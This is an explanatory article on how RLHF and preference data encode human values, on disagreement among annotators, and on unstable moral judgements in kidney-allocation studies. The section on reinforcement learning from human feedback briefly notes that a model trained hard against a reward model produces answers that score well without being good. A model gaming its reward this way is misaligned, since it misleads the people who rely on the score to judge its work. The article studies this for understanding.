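# What building AI systems has revealed about flaws in human values

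## How human values are put into AI systems, and what would make them consistent

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Most of it today concerns language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. After this training, a model will often follow a question with fragments of web page text instead of an answer. Developers have to train it further, but nobody can write a formula for much of what they want from it, such as tact, honesty and a sense of what is harmful.

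Developers collect thousands of judgements from annotators, who are people paid or recruited to rate or compare a model's outputs or to judge cases, and treat those judgements as a record of human values. A system's alignment target is whatever it is supposed to match, whether that is people's choices, their considered judgements or a set of principles. People contradict one another, contradict themselves when asked again, and change their answers with the wording of a question or the layout of a screen. It is unclear whether this happens because the values are flawed, because the questions are bad, or because people reasonably differ.

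### Three ways of collecting values

The most common way to put human values into an AI system is to have annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers use this method because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course based on the book shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and developers use preferences in cases like this. A collection of such choices is called a preference dataset. Annotators can also score each answer out of five, but most developers train on the comparisons and keep the scores as extra information.

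Another way is to ask people to judge a case, such as whether an act is permissible or how harmful a request is. In PluriHarms, a dataset examined in *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), annotators rate the harm of requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers have also put moral dilemmas to the general public.

Developers can also write the values down. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a list of principles called a constitution. As Lambert describes it, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle from the list (for instance, by asking whether it encourages violence) and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A language model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its picks become a preference dataset. A language model that replaces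 a human annotator in this way is called a judge model. Each of its judgements costs less than a cent, while a person's costs a dollar or more. Newer documents of this kind, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, describe the intended behaviour at length, and the current constitution also gives the reasons behind its principles. Lambert points out that outsiders mostly don't know how much effort a company puts into making its model follow the document.

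Constitutional AI also turns written principles into choices between two answers, which the developer uses in training the same way as human choices.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems on people's judgments, took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper used simulated robots and Atari games, not language models. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that better matched a short description of the task, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

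*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set out what became the standard training method for language models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained a model to imitate them so that it would respond to requests at all, before taking three further steps.

1. Compare. For each request the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields a good deal of data. The dataset covered about 33,000 requests.
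2. Fit a reward model. OpenAI took a copy of the language model and replaced its last layer, so that it no longer produced text but a single number for how good an answer is. Training adjusted those numbers until the answers that people preferred tended to score higher.
3. Train against it. The language model answered some 31,000 requests for which nobody had supplied any judgement. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

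In the last step, the score replaces the annotator, and no person looks at the individual answers. The score is an imperfect measure, so a model trained hard enough to raise it produces answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved further from its starting point.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers reward correct answers directly. Preference training is still used in areas that have no answer key. Lambert thinks its remaining role is largely to shape style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and Ghafouri and colleagues add that it is still central to safety training.

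### The Bradley–Terry formula

The fitting step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

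During training, each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to that choice. If the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty over many thousands of choices.

Using the formula means assuming that each answer has a single hidden quality, that the person choosing perceives it with some error, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in quality between the two answers. Mistakes would then vanish when the difference is huge. Christiano and colleagues rejected that implication because people make mistakes at a steady rate however easy the question, so they built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Their annotators could also say that they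 were unable to compare two clips, but those replies were not used to train the reward model because the formula cannot represent them. The formula also treats each choice as unaffected by the one before, although Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples.

Very different groups of annotators can produce the same count. Suppose 100 annotators each choose once between A and B, and 73 pick A. Perhaps all of them waver but lean slightly towards A, as the formula assumes. The same count could also come from 73 people who firmly prefer A and 27 who just as firmly prefer B, or from 100 people with no preference who always pick the answer on the left, if A was on the left 73 times. In every case, the reward model scores A one point higher than B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects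 annotators' judgements but is not given to the reward model as input. This includes the annotators' own values and the position of an answer on the screen.

### What consistent preferences would look like

If people had settled preferences of the kind the formula describes, their answers would be the same no matter how they were asked, apart from some mistakes. This property is called coherence, and it consists of four conditions.

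Someone with consistent values should give the same answer when asked the same question again, unless they have a reason to change it. If they say on Monday that they prefer a window seat to an aisle seat, they should say so again on Thursday. But if they hurt a knee on Wednesday and now want the aisle, that is not a contradiction.

Equivalent wordings of a question should also get the same answer. A shopper who is happy to buy minced beef labelled "80% lean" should be happy to buy it labelled "20% fat". Psychologists call it a framing effect when a change of wording changes the answer but not the meaning.

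People's preferences also should not depend on how we measure them, such as by asking them to choose between options or to say how much they would pay for each. Someone who would choose the bistro over the steakhouse should not be willing to pay more for a table at the steakhouse.

Finally, preferences should not form a cycle. A person who prefers the comedy to the thriller, the thriller to the documentary and the documentary to the comedy has no best film for tonight, because whichever they choose, they like another one better. A reward model gives each film a number, and numbers cannot form a cycle, so the model must get at least one of the three choices wrong. A group's majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each member's preferences are consistent. If one friend ranks curry above pizza above sushi, a second ranks pizza above sushi above curry, and a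 third ranks sushi above curry above pizza, then a majority prefers curry to pizza, a majority prefers pizza to sushi, and a majority prefers sushi to curry.

Coherence is a modest demand, since even a bigot can meet all four conditions. It matters for RLHF because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, including that the person can compare any two options and that the preferences contain no cycles. This result justifies giving every answer one score. Lambert thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, sometimes run in cycles and have many dimensions. This seems too sweeping for easy cases. When one answer is plainly wrong and the other right, most people will choose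 the same way on any day and under any wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, though they are otherwise severe critics of preference data. These problems arise in value-laden cases, where psychologists had found them decades before anyone built a reward model.

### What psychology had already found

The political scientist Philip Converse studied surveys that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times, usually about two years apart. He reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice running, when coin tosses would have given ten. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched much less well after four years than after two, but the match was almost as poor after two. Their party loyalties were far more stable than their views on policy. Converse concluded that many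 of them had no opinion on the policy questions and gave an answer anyway, which is called a non-attitude. Later research, summarised by Ghafouri and colleagues, found that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Converse's respondents may have been inconsistent because foreign aid was remote from their lives, but Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a contradiction in people who knew the exact odds and payoffs. They used pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The 173 participants, all male students, first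 chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time 127 of them (73%) had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one. Most of them had described their preferences as more than slight, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to differences in how people set prices and make choices. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough. Someone choosing has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. When the experimenters asked for buying prices instead, reversals became less common but did not disappear. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, went through every choice and every price three times, and heard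 their earlier answers before giving the final ones. After choosing the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher more than half the time. One student chose the safer of two bets all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked in an interview whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he answered "Yeah." *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

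Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman added wording to the list of causes in 1981. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", though the two phrases carry the same information. In 1995 Slovic drew the general conclusion that people have no complete ranking of everything they might have to choose between. Much of the time they have constructed preferences, which they put together when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

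An annotator comparing two chatbot answers to a question about, say, assisted dying may well construct a preference on the spot, because the comparison is unfamiliar, their pay may depend on speed, and they have to give an answer.

### What an odd answer may be

Ghafouri and colleagues use this older research to sort annotators' answers into four types, which differ in how much an answer reveals about the annotator's values. They have tried the scheme on existing preference data.

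When people rate something they have no real preference about, their answer is a non-attitude and reveals nothing about their values. Typically, someone asked to rate a chatbot's routine greeting has no reason to prefer anything, so they give a more or less random number. Non-attitudes can be detected by asking again, because the same person will rate the same thing very differently on another occasion. The remedy is to drop these answers or give them little weight.

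Constructed preferences reflect what a person thinks only at one moment. If a chatbot gives a neutral reply to a controversial question, an annotator may find the reply balanced on one day and evasive on another, and both are fair descriptions. Such answers tend to change with the wording or context, so they call for better questions and cautious interpretation.

A measurement artefact comes from the procedure, as when an annotator misreads the task or the instructions use a word that people understand in different ways. "Helpful", for example, can mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Such differences in interpretation are hard to catch, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency. Finding them takes other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question.

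The real preference remains. It is fairly stable over time, persists when the question is reworded, fits the person's other attitudes and predicts their behavior.

Ghafouri and colleagues admit that the boundaries between their categories are soft, and the sorting may not be necessary. If an annotator prefers A in 75% of contexts, developers could simply record a weak preference for A and train on that. The researchers accept this for constructed preferences, where the variation comes from weighing real considerations. They argue that it fails for non-attitudes, where there is no underlying preference, and for answers that vary with the wording or the order of the options, because a model trained on such data learns to respond to wording and order. This reply is convincing in principle but hard to apply, because most preference datasets never show the same item to the same person twice, and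 without repeats a weak preference can't be distinguished from no preference.

### Flawed values, flawed questions or legitimate difference

Each inconsistency in the data therefore has three competing explanations, and they call for different evidence.

To blame an inconsistency on people's values, one has to show that they had a view, understood the question and were still inconsistent, or that they were swayed by something they would themselves call irrelevant. The inconsistency should persist when the wording is clear, the stakes are real and people have time to think. The bets nearly meet this standard. Even so, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that one "need not call this behavior irrational", and took it as evidence against utility theory as a description of how people decide.

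If the inconsistency comes from the question annotators are asked, improving the question should reduce it, and researchers can test this. The questions often leave a lot of room for improvement. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed what developers had asked their annotators. OpenAI gave the contractors for its WebGPT system a video and detailed instructions to make the comparisons unambiguous, while Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

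In cases of legitimate difference, each person's judgments are steady, but people with different values or circumstances disagree with one another. Whether a developer sees the disagreement as legitimate depends partly on what the dataset is for. Kirk and colleagues distinguish prescriptive projects, which set one standard and treat every departure from it as error, from descriptive ones, which aim to record the variety of people's views. Some teams have not decided which approach they are taking. Kirk and colleagues found a paper on text summaries that called the evaluation of a summary "subjective and multidimensional" and, on the same page, discussed disagreement between annotators as noise that one might hope to average away.

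Constructed preferences are the hardest to assign to any of the three. The annotator who likes a neutral reply when thinking of fairness, but dislikes it when thinking of candour, is applying two defensible standards without a settled rule for weighing them against each other. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether we expect people to have such a rule before anyone asks for it.

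## Disagreement between annotators in preference datasets

Developers have known since the first RLHF experiments on language models that their annotators disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI asked annotators which of two summaries of an online post was better. Two annotators who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or some researchers may have deferred to others.

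*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that annotators screened by OpenAI agreed with each other 73% of the time, while a second, unscreened group agreed 77% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers, who mostly used their own judgment of what was helpful or harmful, agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time.

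In OpenAI's summarization project, taking the majority view of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the company usually collected only one label per pair of summaries so that it could cover more pairs. A dataset with only one label per pair doesn't show where annotators would disagree.

### Two datasets with the individual labels restored

Other developers collect several labels per pair but publish only the merged result. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and either called a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, over 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a one-point difference as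 a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They also restored the highly disputed pairs that the makers of HelpSteer2 had left out of the public version.

A pair of answers "diverges" here if annotators disagree about which is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on opposite sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

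The study also reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators each pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted version, which penalizes opposite strong preferences much more than a slight preference against a tie. They found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. For a rough comparison, OpenAI's 72% agreement would be a kappa of 0.44 if annotators chose each side equally often.

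### What the annotators disagreed about

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, then sorted those causes into ten categories in four classes. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
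| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
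| Refusals | Safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one answer rejects the idea and the other lists ways | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One answer declares a garbled sum impossible and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
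| Errors | Mistakes and made-up facts | An answer to a number theory question names an unsuitable algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is a matter of taste. Length plays a part in about two out of five disputes, and if one annotator prefers a 53-word answer about necklaces and another prefers a 356-word one, that isn't a flaw in either person's values. Other disputes come from unclear requests, where each annotator may have picked the better answer to a different reading of the question. Model errors account for a minority of cases, and in those the annotators may share a standard but differ in whether they noticed the error or how much they minded it.

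Annotators' disagreements involve values mainly when they concern refusals. Disputes over safety and over kinds of refusal are common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. MultiPref includes requests from an Anthropic collection for which crowdworkers deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers, which probably explains much of the difference. How much moral disagreement an audit finds depends on what people asked the model. Some disputes over refusals are also more about manners than morals. When both answers decline to accept a premise, the annotators may be disagreeing about whether the model should have lectured the user.

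The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs themselves and did not interview the annotators. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6, so the percentages are approximate.

### Reward models and judge models on divided pairs

Merging annotators' votes gives a three-to-one split the same label as a four-to-nil vote. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects reward models, which ideally would give two answers similar scores when annotators are divided over them. They trained several reward models, each built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points apart when most annotators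 called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, it rose to 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

Reward models are trained to favour the majority's answer, so a gap between their scores for two answers is not in itself a mistake when annotators were divided. But the size of the gap is not a reliable sign of whether they were divided. The researchers measured this by the chance that a small gap correctly distinguishes a strongly divided pair from an agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the merged one did not help.

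Their alternative, a distributional reward model, gives each answer a spread of scores. It predicts a mean μ, for how good people find the answer on average, and a standard deviation σ, for how far their opinions vary. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a bell curve with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ allows for the fact that annotators judge similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above that as a significant one, with matching bands for B. Training adjusts the predictions until the area under the curve in each band comes close to the share of annotators who gave that label.

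When both answers in a pair have the same mean reward, the model's prediction depends on the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards. If it is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer A and 23% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

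The distributional model predicted the preferred answer as well as the ordinary models, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. At finding divided pairs, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. An earlier design, from *Distributional Preference Learning*, was slightly worse at finding divided pairs and much worse at predicting the preferred answer. These gains are modest, and a model that scores 0.65 still ranks a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

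Judge models were just as decisive. On MultiPref, a judge model declared a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators had split over whether to comply or refuse, it chose the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. The researchers also used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a public test of chatbots. For 21 of these requests, some models complied and others refused, and the test's judge model chose compliance in all 21. A developer who had chosen the more cautious policy would therefore score lower on requests that people disagree about.

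### Country, politics and identity

If disagreement reflected the values of different societies, annotators should agree much more with people from their own country than with foreigners. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though they were encouraged to pick controversial ones, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' instructions limited answers to 50 words, which removes much of the disagreement over length.

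Rankings of the models changed with region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, while one from Mistral rose seven places in Africa. But the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional movement may be chance. No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of winning when a participant saw it beside three others. The differences persisted among people who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, so they were not only due to people asking about different things. The formatting of answers and the wording of refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

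Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared countries more directly. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with a difficult conversation, and chose among four answers to each. In most sets, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale that separates countries in the World Values Survey, such as traditional versus secular values. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

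People within every country differed widely, but the distributions looked much the same across countries. The researchers suggest that this is because their requests were mundane, whereas the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride. However, their main analysis leaves out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians only 35%. So the countries did differ in how well the default reply suited people, and the wide spread among Americans describes a minority of their choices.

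Age may divide annotators more than politics does. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54. Participants called a tie 65% of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, though only 10% could not name an overall winner. Most had been looking up information, which gives people little reason to judge a model's ethics.

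Annotators' identity affects some kinds of judgement more than others. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links disagreement over labels to annotators' ethnicity and gender in most of the datasets it covers, which deal with matters such as toxic language. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about US elections. Their ideology had its strongest effect on which posts they called speculation, with an association of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most other effects were much smaller. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites Deng and colleagues' analysis of eight datasets, in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

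### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

Disagreement between annotators is an error only if they were supposed to agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues first distinguished prescriptive from descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). To show the difference this makes, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators.

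The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 74% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.20 because chance alone would have produced agreement on about two thirds of the labels. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. A third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech. They agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, no better than the first group. They also tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

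When annotators follow a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that it has a gap, and the developer can fix either. When annotators give their own views, disagreement may reflect a real difference of belief or a mistake, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. Röttger and colleagues consider both methods legitimate but object to projects that choose neither, because the resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor based on a consistent standard.

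Agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.78 because the annotators in the second group had all read the same document, whose writers had settled the hard cases for them. The annotators had not come to share a view of hatred, so the rise doesn't show that their values had become more consistent. This suits a company that wants its model to enforce a policy, but it leaves whoever writes the rules, rather than the annotators, to decide whose values to use. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) also points out that annotators usually leave no record of which guideline they applied, which can make it hard to trace a decision back to the rule behind it.

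### From disagreement to incoherence

Disagreement between annotators doesn't show that any one annotator has incoherent preferences. Someone who always prefers shorter answers and someone who always prefers longer ones are both consistent, but they will disagree whenever two answers differ only in length. Agreement doesn't prove coherence either, since a misleading layout could bias everyone the same way. Testing one person's consistency requires asking them the same question more than once, which these audits rarely do.

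Disagreements between annotators cannot establish that a pair of answers is divisive in itself. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between them. Two students judged each pair. Agreement on the better answer was almost identical in the two formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the choices. But the pairs with the sharpest disagreement were mostly different in each format. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. If a clash of settled values had caused those disagreements, most of them should have appeared in both formats. With only two students per pair, some of the difference between the sets is probably chance, and some may come from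 students who contradicted themselves.

Audits can also understate disagreement, because annotators can only disagree about the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model offers only secular replies, the dataset will never record the difference. The researchers tested 21 models on everyday requests, drawing four answers at a time, and on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests.

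## The same person asked the same question again

Developers who collect moral judgements usually ask each person once and assume the answer would be the same next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with decisions about kidney transplants. More patients need a kidney than there are donors, and some researchers have proposed training AI systems on people's moral judgements to help decide who gets one. In the study, members of the public read descriptions of two imaginary patients and chose which should receive the only kidney available.

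### Kidney patients over ten sessions

The researchers ran two studies, with 30 and 82 recruits. Each asked for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs came back every time, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, so anyone who finished the second study judged each of these pairs 20 times. To make the pairs harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their features. They meant three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. These are two of the pairs from the second study:

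| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Many recruits dropped out, and the results cover only those who gave at least half of the requested answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the controversial ones. A few people split their answers to a controversial pair almost evenly, while others always gave the same answer. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In the first study, which described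 patients by four features instead of five, people gave their usual answer 90–95% of the time on the pairs meant to be controversial, but only one of those pairs divided people.

Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has about a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving different answers if asked twice. Pooling everyone's answers doesn't always settle which option people prefer. In the hard pair above, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that when answers waver this much, it is hard to be certain that people favour A at all.

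The researchers also checked whether people applied the same rules in every session. They trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

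That comparison is too harsh, because 60 answers are too few for a model to learn even a fixed rule exactly. When the researchers generated answers from a rule that never changed, the models trained on separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The models of different people had an advantage because each learned from all of one person's sessions.

### Why the answers changed

The evidence is against carelessness as the explanation for the changed answers. The researchers discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental choices were rare. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the hard pair above, they spent 13.7 seconds on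 average, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The other two controversial pairs showed the same pattern.

The amount of information doesn't explain the changes either. In both pairs in the table, the patients differ on all five features, yet people were 99% stable on one and 86% stable on the other. How close the two patients were by the person's own standards mattered more. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then added up the weighted features to get a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, people with a smaller gap between the two scores were less stable (a correlation of 0.43). Erratic answers tend to produce small weights, which would make every pair look close, but the researchers ruled out this explanation by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

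Some participants may have been indifferent. The survey had no option for a tie, so a person who thought two patients had equal claims could choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their views. Boerstler and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney. A system that helps with such decisions would therefore need to detect when a person has no preference. Developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving out the hard pairs, since these reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

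These people had firm views about clear cases but often had no settled view about close ones. That isn't much of a flaw in their values, and the question causes part of the trouble by forcing a choice. It is still a problem for a developer who records a single answer and treats it as a preference.

### Response stability and model stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with far more people. They invited participants to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and described each patient by eight features. In one of the hardest pairs, each patient had the advantage on four features. Patient A had waited nine years for a kidney to B's seven, had no criminal record while B had committed two serious crimes, was of normal weight while B was underweight, and would be able to work 40 hours a week to B's 30. Patient B had four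 dependent children to A's two, would gain 15 years of life instead of ten, did not drink, and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

The researchers again showed six of the pairs twice in every session. They define a person's response stability on a pair as

response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the pair).

Someone who chooses A in eight out of ten showings has a response stability of 80%. The minimum is 50%, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 66% over six showings, because one side usually gets ahead by chance.

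Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so most often on the pairs with more trade-offs between the patients. The figures are similar for other kinds of moral question. Boerstler and colleagues cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of people reversed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

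Model stability measures whether a person weighs the features the same way from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

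A person can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who always gives the same weight to each feature may still change their answer when two patients are nearly equal, and someone whose weights are shifting may happen to give the same answers to the six repeated pairs. In practice, the two measures had a correlation of 0.65. Model stability tended to be lower when more time had passed between two sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

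These results cover only 404 of the 1,410 people who took part. The rest failed attention checks or completed fewer than three sessions. People who keep coming back to a survey are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so the average participant's answers may have been less stable than those reported.

### Simpler rules and shifting weights

The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people who were more stable than the median on both, 153 who were less stable on both, and about 50 in each of the two mixed groups. They found two patterns of change.

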